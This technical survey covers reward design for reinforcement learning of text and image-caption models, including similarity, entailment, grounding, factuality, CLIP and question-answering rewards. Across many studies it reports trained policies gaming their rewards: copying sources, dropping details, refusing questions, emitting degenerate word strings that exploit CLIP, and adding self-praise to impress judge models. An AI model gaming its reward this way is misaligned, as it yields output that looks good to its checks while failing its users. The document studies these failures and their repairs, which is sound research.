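A reward that keeps rising with similarity discourages useful changes, because an exact copy has the highest similarity. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite English sentences to make them harder for translation systems to translate correctly. When their similarity reward rose up to a cosine of 1.0, the policy made only minimal edits and training collapsed earlier. They replaced it with a reward of +0.5 for any cosine of at least 0.70 and −0.5 below that, so a near-copy scored no higher on similarity than a freer rewrite above the threshold. An automatic measure of translation quality then fell from 0.63 to 0.48, and human ratings of the translations fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100.

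The cap does not protect the meaning very well. Most rewrites that negate the source would probably still score above 0.70. In one published example, an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" became "slumming it with the common folk", which changes the meaning from selling luxury to people to mixing with them. Annotators rated grammar, naturalness and translation quality, but not whether the rewrite kept the meaning. The weights were also lenient. Falling below the threshold reduced the total reward by 0.8 points, and a further drop of 0.16 in the translation score, about the average drop the model achieved, was enough to offset this.

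If there is a reference answer, a trained scorer can learn which differences from it matter. PrefBERT, a 150-million-parameter model from Li and colleagues, reads the reference and the output as one string, so it can compare them word by word instead of compressing each into a separate embedding. The researchers trained it on 19,000 quality ratings, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1, by minimizing the squared error of its predictions.

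Four of the researchers then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave at least 4 out of 5 to 51.0% of the answers from the policy trained on PrefBERT, compared with 41.7% for the policy trained on the overlap measure ROUGE-L, 41.5% for the one trained on the embedding measure BERTScore and 37.8% for the untrained model. The average ratings were closer together, at 3.36, 3.31, 3.23 and 3.21. Part of the gain may come from layout, because the PrefBERT policy used Markdown formatting in 81% of its answers and the untrained model in 29%. The PrefBERT policy's answers averaged 258 words. Answers from a policy trained on a general learned reward model averaged 710 words, and only 31.7% of them were rated 4 or higher.

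### Entailment and shorter summaries

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used entailment as the main reward for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. The dataset, XSum, takes each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The opening often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model trained to imitate it learns to invent facts. Human raters found that the source fully supported only 23.6% of the reference summaries.

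The reward for a summary $y$ of an article $x$ was

$$(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailed} \mid x, y) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where the second term is the KL penalty. The logarithm concentrates training on the worst summaries. Raising the entailment probability from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.10.

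The table shows results for an 11-billion-parameter model. Three people rated each of 100 summaries per method, and the last column gives the average length in tokens:

| Training | Entailed, by classifier | Supported, by people | Covers the main point, by people | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Imitation of entailed references only | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
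| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |

The reward worked much better than using the same classifier to filter the training data, and copying increased only slightly. But the classifier's scores were far too high. Raters were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation, and a majority rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the best model. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador although the article never gave his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts from its own training instead of the article.

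The summaries also became shorter because removing a claim is a safe way to avoid an error. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being supported, ten claims are all supported only about 60% of the time. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's verdict changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail. For example, people "arrested on suspicion of manslaughter" were later described only as "arrested".

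Raters still preferred the shorter summaries, so the loss was acceptable for one-sentence news summaries. But a model with 220 million parameters lost too much, as its summaries shrank to half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty works less well with a small reference model because it assigns relatively high probability to uninformative summaries.

### Copying from the sources

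Copying becomes a larger problem when the policy answers questions from several retrieved passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the usual reward for this task, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the passages. If $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences with support, $s_a$ the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, and $\rho$ the fraction of sentences it copied, the reward is

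$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

The source text nearly always supports sentences copied from it, so $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$. Each additional copied sentence therefore raises the reward, even if the model's own sentences become no more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, with this reward. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the answers contain the correct facts.

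| Training | Reward | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training with plain GRPO made the model copy more and say less. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. Adding a penalty for copied words made the model decline most questions. Each penalty blocked one way to raise the reward but left the others available.

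Their repair, Authored-Sentence Credit, changes what earns reward. A sentence gets credit only if it passes three tests:

- Less than half of its words lie in passages of five or more words copied verbatim.
- The question alone does not support it.
- The retrieved passages do support it, with more credit when the checker is more certain.

Training then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, instead of giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Copied, empty and unsupported sentences always get the lowest advantage in the group.

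Across five test collections, the share of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences that lacked support fell from 4.7% to 2.9%. The number of supported sentences it wrote itself rose from 2.2 to 3.0 per answer, and refusals fell from 4.9% to 0.2%. Human checkers found 24.8% of another model's sentences unsupported after this training, compared with 33.2% before; that model was Llama-3.1-8B. The method has two known gaps: it counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, and the trained model now tends to answer even when the passages don't contain the answer. Pham and colleagues consider the ordinary reward sufficient where users want verbatim quotations.

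### Accuracy, detail and relevance in long answers

Many questions come without a source text, so a reward for factual accuracy must use evidence from elsewhere. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used a language model to split each answer into claims and check them against web search results. Running these steps in parallel cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, but the checking models occupied 32 high-end GPUs.

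The researchers report that rewarding accuracy alone can lead to much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which $F$ have support, they used

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the starting model's answer}]$$

The first term measures accuracy, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality, as judged by a language model. Answers in the wrong format get −1. The extra 1 in the first denominator also favors detail a little, because an answer with one claim, if supported, gets 0.5 on that term, while an answer with twenty claims, all supported, gets 0.95.

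The next table gives averages over six test sets for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the starting model's.

| Reward terms | Accurate claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy, detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
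| Accuracy, relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In this comparison, rewarding accuracy alone did not reduce detail, possibly because of the extra 1, but it reduced relevance, and adding the detail term made this worse. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Only adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50%, and a larger weight on detail lowered it below 50% again. A reward for detail therefore works as a fix only when combined with a check that the details answer the question.

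These gains still need confirmation. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the method with a tenth of the original optimization. On biographies, accuracy rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per answer. A run this short cannot refute the original result. The study did show that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, although such claims were no more common in this method's answers than in those of other methods.

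Amatya and colleagues also found that a model said far less after training with FAITH, a general method for improving factual accuracy whose reward was built for short questions with a known answer. Its biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model. FAITH still had the highest accuracy of all the methods on that test, at 37.4%, so accuracy figures should be reported with the number of supported claims.

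Where two human annotators agreed, the claim checker was correct on about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on such a checker would therefore lose reward for some true claims, most likely those that are hard to confirm with a web search.

Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite failure. Answers become long and less accurate, as Mahmoud and colleagues saw under rubric rewards. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counters this by adding a precision reward that requires each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct. On the medical test HealthBench, the win rate against the starting model rose from 22.1% to 74.1%, while coverage of the rubric stayed about the same.

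### Prediction tests

A prediction test can measure omissions without a list of required facts. *Keep it Simple* uses a fill-in-the-blank model for this, and designers also reward image captions by how well another model can answer questions from them. Such a test rewards keeping the information that helps the predictor, which may be only part of what a reader needs.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model at LinkedIn to summarise a member's profile, career records, searches and job activity, about 5,000 tokens in all. A larger, fixed model then read only the summary and a new job posting and predicted whether the member would apply. The researchers tried three rewards. The first was 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The second used the predictor's confidence:

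$$R = (2y-1)\,\big(\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})\big)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the member applied and 0 otherwise. The third scored a ranking of several jobs.

The confidence reward is 0.41 when the predictor assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6, and 4.6 when it assigns 0.99. The correct-or-wrong reward is 1 in both cases. The confidence reward therefore favors decisive evidence, and the policy concentrated on recent job activity and used little from the other sources. In one example, the summary even included a conclusion for the predictor: "The relevance score for these job types is extremely high".

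A judge model rated these summaries at 84.7% for accuracy and 75% for conciseness, compared with 89.5% and 94% for summaries trained with the correct-or-wrong reward. The judge's coverage scores were almost equal, at 80.1% and 80.7%, so the evidence that the policy neglected sources comes mainly from reading the summaries. Summaries from a policy trained on correct predictions raised the score of LinkedIn's engagement predictor from 0.743 to 0.769, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while adding up to 750 tokens of the raw text raised it only to 0.747.

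Rewarding prediction also encourages the model to invent plausible details. Some summaries ended with a list of jobs the member might like, which had no firm basis in the data. Arora and colleagues stopped this by giving a reward of −1 to any output with more than one paragraph. The model could still invent details within the paragraph. For a teacher whose profile contained only a current role and education, it added proficiency in Microsoft Office. Arora and colleagues regard such guesses as useful for recommending jobs, but a summary meant to preserve its source should not contain them.

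In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) study running summaries of long documents and conversations. They argue that a policy rewarded only for predicting later events can earn the reward with invented text that happens to fit. They therefore add a second reward that measures how much the new summary helps a model predict the material it summarises, since invented text does not help with that. A simpler precaution is to include questions about the past, as *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) does by testing summaries on both past and future responses.

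*SUMONE* (2026) tests the source directly. A model tries to reconstruct hidden blocks of the original from the summary, and a judge scores each reconstruction for precision, $p_i$, and recall, $r_i$. For a summary $S$ and a set $\Omega$ of hidden blocks, the reward is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length. The recall score makes omissions costly and the precision score does the same for inventions. The length penalty is necessary because the easiest summary to reconstruct a text from is one that copies most of it.

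## Rewards for similarity between image and caption

A scorer cannot compare a picture with a caption word by word, so designers usually use CLIP, a model from OpenAI. CLIP has one network for images and one for texts, and both produce embeddings of the same length in a shared space (512 numbers in a widely used version), so the cosine between a picture's embedding and a caption's embedding measures how well they match.

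CLIP learned this from 400 million pictures with captions from the web. Training takes a batch of pairs, with image embeddings $v_i$ and caption embeddings $c_i$, and minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i, c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(v_i, c_j)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is low when an image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption and the other images.

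Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a measure of caption quality:

$$\text{CLIP-S} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\ 0)$$

Hessel et al. never observed a negative cosine similarity between image and caption, and most values lay between 0 and 0.4, so CLIP-S multiplies the cosine by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so with GRPO this factor matters only when CLIP-S is combined with other rewards.

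CLIP-S uses no reference captions, yet it agreed with expert ratings better than CIDEr, which used four or five (a rank correlation of 0.512 compared with 0.439). It scored a correct caption higher than one with a single wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", 87.2% of the time. But when both captions were correct and written by people, it matched the raters' preference only 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those raters saw a reference caption instead of the image, which puts CLIP-S at some disadvantage.

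### Training on CLIP-S alone

Reference captions tend to mention only the most obvious objects, so a policy rewarded for matching them learns to leave out everything else. For a photograph of a rainy airport, a policy trained on CIDEr wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway", which would fit many other pictures. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted captions that distinguish a picture from others. They trained a captioner to imitate the human captions in COCO, a collection of photographs with five captions each, and then continued with self-critical training on different rewards.

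To measure how distinctive the captions were, they used each one as a search query and counted how often the right picture came first:

| Training | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Right picture first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S reward | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CLIP-S and grammar reward | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |
| Human captions | – | – | 29.5% |

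With CLIP-S as the only reward, the retrieval rate doubled and passed that of the human captions, but the model's captions became ungrammatical. The airport caption now ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn", and one for a picture of boats ended "mountain horizon horizon area horizon ear motion". The captions for some elephants and a man on a bicycle also ended with "motion", "stance" and "ear". Because these words fit every picture, they can't help tell pictures apart, and they probably raise the similarity to photographs in general. CLIP's training did not require it to recognise well-formed sentences, and Cho and colleagues' objective had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to ordinary English.

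The retrieval rates call for some caution because the search engine in this test was also a CLIP model. A policy that has learned to write captions that score highly with CLIP will do well in a CLIP search, even if people would not find the captions more distinctive. Part of the gain may therefore come from fitting CLIP, and the lead over human captions is weak evidence that the policy describes images better.

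Cho and colleagues also had annotators write phrases about the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images, and measured the share of those words that each caption contained. For backgrounds, the share rose from 13.1% with the CIDEr reward to 20.8% with CLIP-S. This test does not depend on CLIP, but it does not penalize extra words. The published code also matches words inside other words, so the "on" in "motion" counts as a match.

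### A second scorer for grammar

The repair was a grammar scorer, a small network that reads CLIP's text embedding and estimates the probability $g$ that a caption is grammatical. Its positive examples were human captions. For the negative ones, a program damaged human captions in one of five ways chosen at random:

- repeating a sequence of up to three words
- removing such a sequence
- inserting random words
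- replacing words with random ones
- shuffling the whole caption

Cho and colleagues trained this network together with CLIP's text encoder, kept CLIP's original loss so that the encoder could still match captions to pictures, and left the image encoder unchanged. The new reward was

$$R = 2 \times \text{CLIP-S} + g$$

CLIP-S is about 0.1 higher for the CLIP-trained policy than for the CIDEr-trained one, and that difference adds only 0.2 to this reward. A policy loses more than that if its $g$ falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The word strings disappeared, CIDEr recovered to 71.0, and the retrieval rate stayed well above that of the CIDEr-trained policy. The airport caption became "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal", which is slightly odd but mentions the rain's effect. Computing this reward requires no human captions, but the method still uses them, first to train the captioner by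 imitation and then to train the scorer.

Ten people then compared captions for 50 images. Overall, they preferred the repaired policy in 51.0% of judgments and the CIDEr-trained one in 30.8%, with the rest ties. They preferred the repaired policy to imitation alone by 49.0% to 41.8%, but with so few images that lead could easily be chance. On relations between objects, the repaired policy and imitation were nearly equal, at 44.6% and 44.2%. Nobody rated captions from training on CLIP-S alone, so the comparison supports the combined reward but not similarity by itself.

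### Word order and relations

A grammar scorer cannot detect when a well-formed sentence names the right objects but gets the relation between them wrong. For example, the repaired policy described a man riding a bicycle beside a train as "a person walking on a bike". CLIP-S is also poorly suited to correcting such errors, because CLIP often treats a caption almost as an unordered bag of words.

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP on pairs of captions that contain the same words in a different order. CLIP chose the correct caption for an image 63% of the time when the captions swapped the objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and 62% of the time when they swapped two objects' properties, where chance is 50% in both cases.

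The researchers traced the problem to the training loss. A batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the model can find the right caption without using word order. Consistent with this, shuffling the words of every caption barely reduced most models' ability to find the matching pictures. The researchers then added similar images and captions with swapped words to the batches. The resulting model, NegCLIP, had higher accuracy, reaching 81% on relations and 71% on properties.

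*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) later tested CLIP on artificial scenes such as a red cube beside a blue sphere. CLIP chose between the correct caption and one with the colours swapped with 50–56% accuracy. A linear classifier could identify an object's colour with at least 95% accuracy from the image embedding alone, and almost perfectly from the text embedding. The information is therefore present in both embeddings, but the cosine between them doesn't use it. Multiplying the text embeddings by one matrix, trained on swapped captions, recovered part of this information, which makes it a simple way to improve a scorer.

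The problem persists in newer encoders. For *CompoSET* (2026), Delisle and Perona made pairs of nearly identical images that differ in one detail, such as the colour of a tin, with a caption for each. A model passes if both correct pairings score higher than both incorrect ones, which random scores would achieve 16.7% of the time. None of 22 encoders reached that level. The best, a version of Google's SigLIP-2, passed on 13.9% of the pairs. Results below chance are unsurprising, because an encoder whose scores barely change with the edit gives the same caption the higher score for both images and fails.

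The encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the tests when one object changed colour, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% when two objects exchanged colours. The exception, DreamLIP, had learned from detailed captions and passed 18.6%. NegCLIP passed 7.0% of all tests, compared with 4.4% for the CLIP version it started from, so its large gains on the older test carried over only slightly. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports a gain of 14.4 points over CLIP on the older relation test, but this gain may also carry over only slightly.

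The *CompoSET* criterion is stricter than a reward needs, because training only compares captions of the same image, never different images. Still, a policy gains little from correcting a swapped colour if its scorer is barely sensitive to the swap. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model that was shown the images and chose between the options, passed 42.5% of a 200-item subset, at a much higher cost per comparison. Two smaller or cheaper models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed only 12.0% and 13.0%, so replacing CLIP with a judge model does not guarantee a reliable scorer.

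*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) defends CLIP as a reward. An image generator trained on CLIP's scores with GRPO improved at counting and at giving objects the right properties, both known weaknesses of CLIP. The paper argues that a scorer can be wrong in absolute terms and still be useful, because GRPO uses only the order and spacing of scores within a group. A check on ten counting prompts supported this. But choosing between two swapped captions is also a relative comparison, and CLIP's ranking is unreliable there.

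A simpler problem is that CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, so long captions are cut off. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which researchers introduced an error into each of 22,000 captions averaging 150 words. In 43% of cases the error came after the cut-off and the score did not change. Over the whole set, the median cosine fell only from 0.303 to 0.294, a difference of about 0.02 in CLIP-S. A designer who wants detailed captions needs an encoder with a longer limit or has to score the caption in parts.

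### Training the scorer on the policy's own mistakes

Cho and colleagues had to guess which kinds of damage the policy would produce. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, collected the real ones. Their method, Self-Cap, has three steps:

1. Train one captioner on CLIP-S and another on PAC-S, a variant of CLIP-S whose encoder has had further training on cleaner captions. Both learn to write degenerate captions.
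2. Fine-tune CLIP with each image's human caption as the match and the two degenerate captions as additional mismatches.
3. Freeze this new scorer and use it as the reward for a fresh captioner.

The table shows the results with one type of image encoder:

| Reward | CIDEr | Repeated words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 129.0 | 1.4 |
| CLIP-S | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| PAC-S | 40.7 | 5.1 |
| Self-Cap | 81.4 | 2.6 |

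When Moratelli and colleagues replaced the collected mistakes with hand-made ones, similar to Cho and colleagues' corruptions, CIDEr reached only 41.2. Adding the hand-made mistakes to the collected ones also made the scorer worse, with a CIDEr of 60.4. This is probably because a policy trained to maximize a reward fails in a few particular ways that random errors seldom resemble.

Still, Self-Cap is not clearly better than a separate grammar score. With the type of image encoder that Cho and colleagues had used, it scored 72.0 on CIDEr, compared with 71.0 for their repaired policy, and it repeated slightly more words. In the main experiment, searches using Self-Cap's captions ranked the right image first 47.1% of the time, but the searches again relied on a CLIP model. The scorer is also trained only on the first round of mistakes, and a longer run could lead the policy to make new ones.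 Laban and colleagues kept retraining their classifier while their simplification policy learned for this reason.

### Where similarity rewards remain in use

Direct similarity is no longer the main reward for captioning. *Re³Cap* (2026) lists it as one of several approaches, with examples from 2022 to 2024. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) names three views that now shape the field. These assess a caption by its usefulness for a later task, by its correctness and completeness, or by whether judges prefer it, rather than by its similarity to the image.

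Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Identity Mapping*, warn that CLIP-type rewards invite gaming because the encoders handle relations poorly. Their alternative avoids comparing text with images. A program searches a large collection for the five texts most similar to the policy's caption and takes the images that belong to them. With $v$ as the embedding of the original image and $x_1, \dots, x_5$ as those of the retrieved images, all scaled to length 1, the reward is

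$$R = \left\| \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} x_k \right\| + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{\cos(v, x_k)}{2^{k-1}}$$

The first term is high when the retrieved images resemble one another, which suggests that the caption is specific. The second is high when they resemble the original image. Every comparison is between two texts or two images, and Koishigarina and colleagues' results suggest that text embeddings and image embeddings each preserve information about which property belongs to which object.

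On 500 COCO images, this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on questions about relations from 23.8 to 44.2, while the precision of the objects it named fell from 82.4% to 80.3%. Most of the gain came from the second term, which alone raised the relation score by 17.4 points, compared with 0.9 for the first term. The first term's small effect is unsurprising because it ignores the original image, so a detailed description of a different picture could get the maximum score.

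Similarity can also be one of several rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Before Reasoning*, trained models to describe an image before solving a problem about it. Their similarity reward used FG-CLIP, a variant of CLIP built for finer detail, and stopped rising once similarity reached a threshold. They added rewards for keywords from a stronger model's description and for the output format. Even with the cap, outputs grew long and repetitive. Accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 69.8% before this stage to 69.1% after it. Adding a length penalty cut the average output from 486 to 359 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.4%.

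## Rewards for what can be recovered from a caption

Another kind of reward measures how useful a caption is to a reader who cannot see the image. In training, a fixed model takes the place of that reader. It either answers questions about the image from the caption alone or generates a new image from the caption, and a program scores the result.

### Questions answered from the caption

Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The policy writes several captions for an image, and a text-only model of similar size then reads each one and answers multiple-choice questions about the image. The reward is its accuracy:

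$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[M(c, \mathrm{shuffle}(q_k)) = a_k\big]$$

Here $c$ is the caption, $M$ the text-only model, $q_k$ a question drawn at random from those about the image, and $a_k$ its correct answer. The prompt tells $M$ to choose "cannot answer" when the caption doesn't contain the answer, and that choice earns no reward.

Suppose the image shows a market stall, and the four questions ask for the price on the sign (£2), the colour of a boy's boots (yellow), the position of a dog (under the table) and the number of sellers (two). If $M$ answers each question once, four captions might score as follows:

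| Caption | Price | Boots | Dog | Sellers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at a fruit market. | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| A boy in yellow boots at an apple stall, £2 a kilo. | Right | Right | – | – | 0.5 |
| The same, plus: A dog sleeps under the table. There are three sellers. | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 0.75 |
| The same with two sellers, plus: A church clock shows noon. | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |

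GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of −1.52, −0.17, 0.51 and 1.18. The last caption gets the largest advantage even though it mentions a clock that isn't in the image, because none of the questions is about a clock.

The reward depends on the quality of its questions. A larger model wrote five per image, but some could be answered without the image. Xing and colleagues therefore had Qwen2.5-VL-3B answer every question four times with the image and four times without it. They kept the questions it usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Training on rejected questions instead lowered the average score by only 1.1%, partly because the strict filter also rejected many questions that could rarely or never be answered without the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was also the starting policy, so the remaining questions were mostly about things the policy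 could already see, and the reward mainly teaches it to include those things in its captions.

Language models also tend to choose answers in certain positions, so the program shuffles the options every time. Averaging repeated draws reduces the remaining noise. With a single draw, the second caption in the table would score 0 or 1 with equal probability; the average of four draws has a standard deviation of 0.25. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 images, the trained captioner scored 47.3 with one draw per caption, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight.

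One question per image produced most of the improvement, raising the average on five tests from 40.6 to 48.0. Two or three questions raised it to 48.5. The policy isn't given the questions, so it has to mention anything they might cover. This makes training efficient, but it also encourages the policy to list everything.

### The comparison with judge models

Xing and colleagues also trained the same captioner on scores from two judge models. They then measured how well a text-only model could answer questions using the captions. The untrained captioner averaged 39.9 over eleven question sets.

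With UnifiedReward, a three-billion-parameter judge, the score fell to 38.4. This judge was trained on short captions from image-generation datasets and scored short outputs higher, so the outputs shrank to just ":description". The other judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, scored long captions higher. The policy added irrelevant passages and praise for its own work, but its score rose to 42.5. A reward based on question answering raised the score to 48.3, equal to that of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Most of the gain came from charts and infographics, where a caption can copy out the numbers.

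Xing and colleagues conclude that judge rewards are "fundamentally unreliable", which goes well beyond this evidence. Both judges were small, and each gave one overall mark from 1 to 5 without a list of criteria. The test also closely resembles the question-answering reward, and even uses a fine-tuned version of the same text-only model, so a captioner trained on that reward has an obvious advantage.

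Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026), in *RubiCap*, obtained much better results from a small judge. For each image, a strong model compared the policy's caption with captions from five other models and wrote pass-or-fail criteria for what the policy had missed or got wrong. For one photograph of a cake, a criterion required the caption to give the words written on the cake. A text-only 7B judge then checked the criteria. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting 3B captioner to the published CapRL-3B in 62% of comparisons on one set of images and 59% on another. When a judge instead gave one overall score, using a reference caption for comparison, the smaller policies also learned to add self-praise to their captions. The 3B version won only 7.8% of comparisons with its starting model. The written criteria therefore seem to matter more than whether a judge is involved.

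Ye and colleagues tested both published captioners, along with one that they had trained on a mixture of rewards. CaptionQA measures how well a text-only model answers questions from the captions, DCScore measures correctness and completeness, and CapArena records a judge's preferences between captions:

| 3B captioner | CaptionQA | DCScore | CapArena | Length relative to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
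| Untrained | 70.0 | 43.3 | −34.0 | 1.0 |
| CapRL | 82.6 | 48.6 | −50.6 | 3.1 |
| RubiCap | 71.1 | 43.0 | −29.5 | 1.1 |
| Ye and colleagues' mixture | 75.0 | 50.8 | −3.8 | 1.3 |

CapRL is far ahead on the test most like its own reward but last on the judge's preferences. The CapArena result isn't settled, though, because *CCCaption* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge and found the opposite order, with CapRL-3B scoring 17.56 and its starting model scoring −6.89.

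*CapRL++* (Yang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the successor to CapRL, makes the weaker claim that judge rewards "can be unreliable in practice". In its experiments, a judge reward raised a video captioner's average score from 41.2 to 44.7, while a question-answering reward raised it to 47.5.

### Captions as training data

More independent evidence comes from using the captions to train other models. Xing and colleagues had CapRL-3B caption five million images, then inserted an extra stage of training on these captions into the training of three new vision-language models. The table gives the averages over twelve tests, in which the new models saw the images themselves:

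| Captions in the extra stage | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
| ShareGPT4V, 1 million | 56.7 | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| DenseFusion, 1 million | 57.1 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| CapRL, 1 million | 59.7 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| CapRL, 5 million | 62.0 | 63.8 | 62.2 |

When CapRL-3B rewrote the captions for the same images, the smallest model's average rose from 56.7 to 58.7 with ShareGPT4V and from 57.1 to 59.9 with DenseFusion. The advantage therefore does not come from better images.

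The captions therefore contain information that other models can learn from, not just phrases that suit one answering model. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the reward, because the comparison includes no captions from the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B or from the judge-trained captioners. Captions from Huang and colleagues' rubric-trained models also make good training data. Training on them gave averages between 42.99 and 43.18 on nine tests, compared with 41.75 for training on GPT-4V's captions.

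### A limit on length

*CapRL++* adds a length reward to the accuracy reward. For a caption of $|c|$ tokens it is

$$R_{\text{len}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & |c| \le 2048 \\ 1 - \dfrac{|c| - 2048}{1024} & 2048 < |c| \le 3072 \\ 0 & |c| > 3072 \end{cases}$$

The length reward has the same shape as the soft penalty for long reasoning. A caption of 2,560 tokens gets half of it. Without this reward, captions kept growing during training, because each extra detail might answer a question, and more than 30% of the samples reached the maximum output length. Adding it stabilized caption lengths, left accuracy on video tests about the same, and made generating the samples about 9% faster.

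The limit stops runaway lists but does not make captions concise. All captions below 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, get the same length reward, so GRPO does not favor a 100-word caption over a 1,000-word one with the same accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also used stronger models to write the questions and enlarged the training set to 100,000 images. On a separate caption test, their 3B model's coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 and its factuality from 79.3 to 80.5. The untrained 72B model had lower coverage (69.7) but higher factuality (83.8).

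### Drawing the image again

The other approach is to give the caption to an image generator and compare the new image with the original. If $F$ is the captioner and $G$ the generator, the reward for an image $x$ is

$$R = \mathrm{sim}\big(x,\ G(F(x))\big)$$

This is usually called cycle consistency, because the image is converted to text and back. It requires only images, without questions or reference captions.

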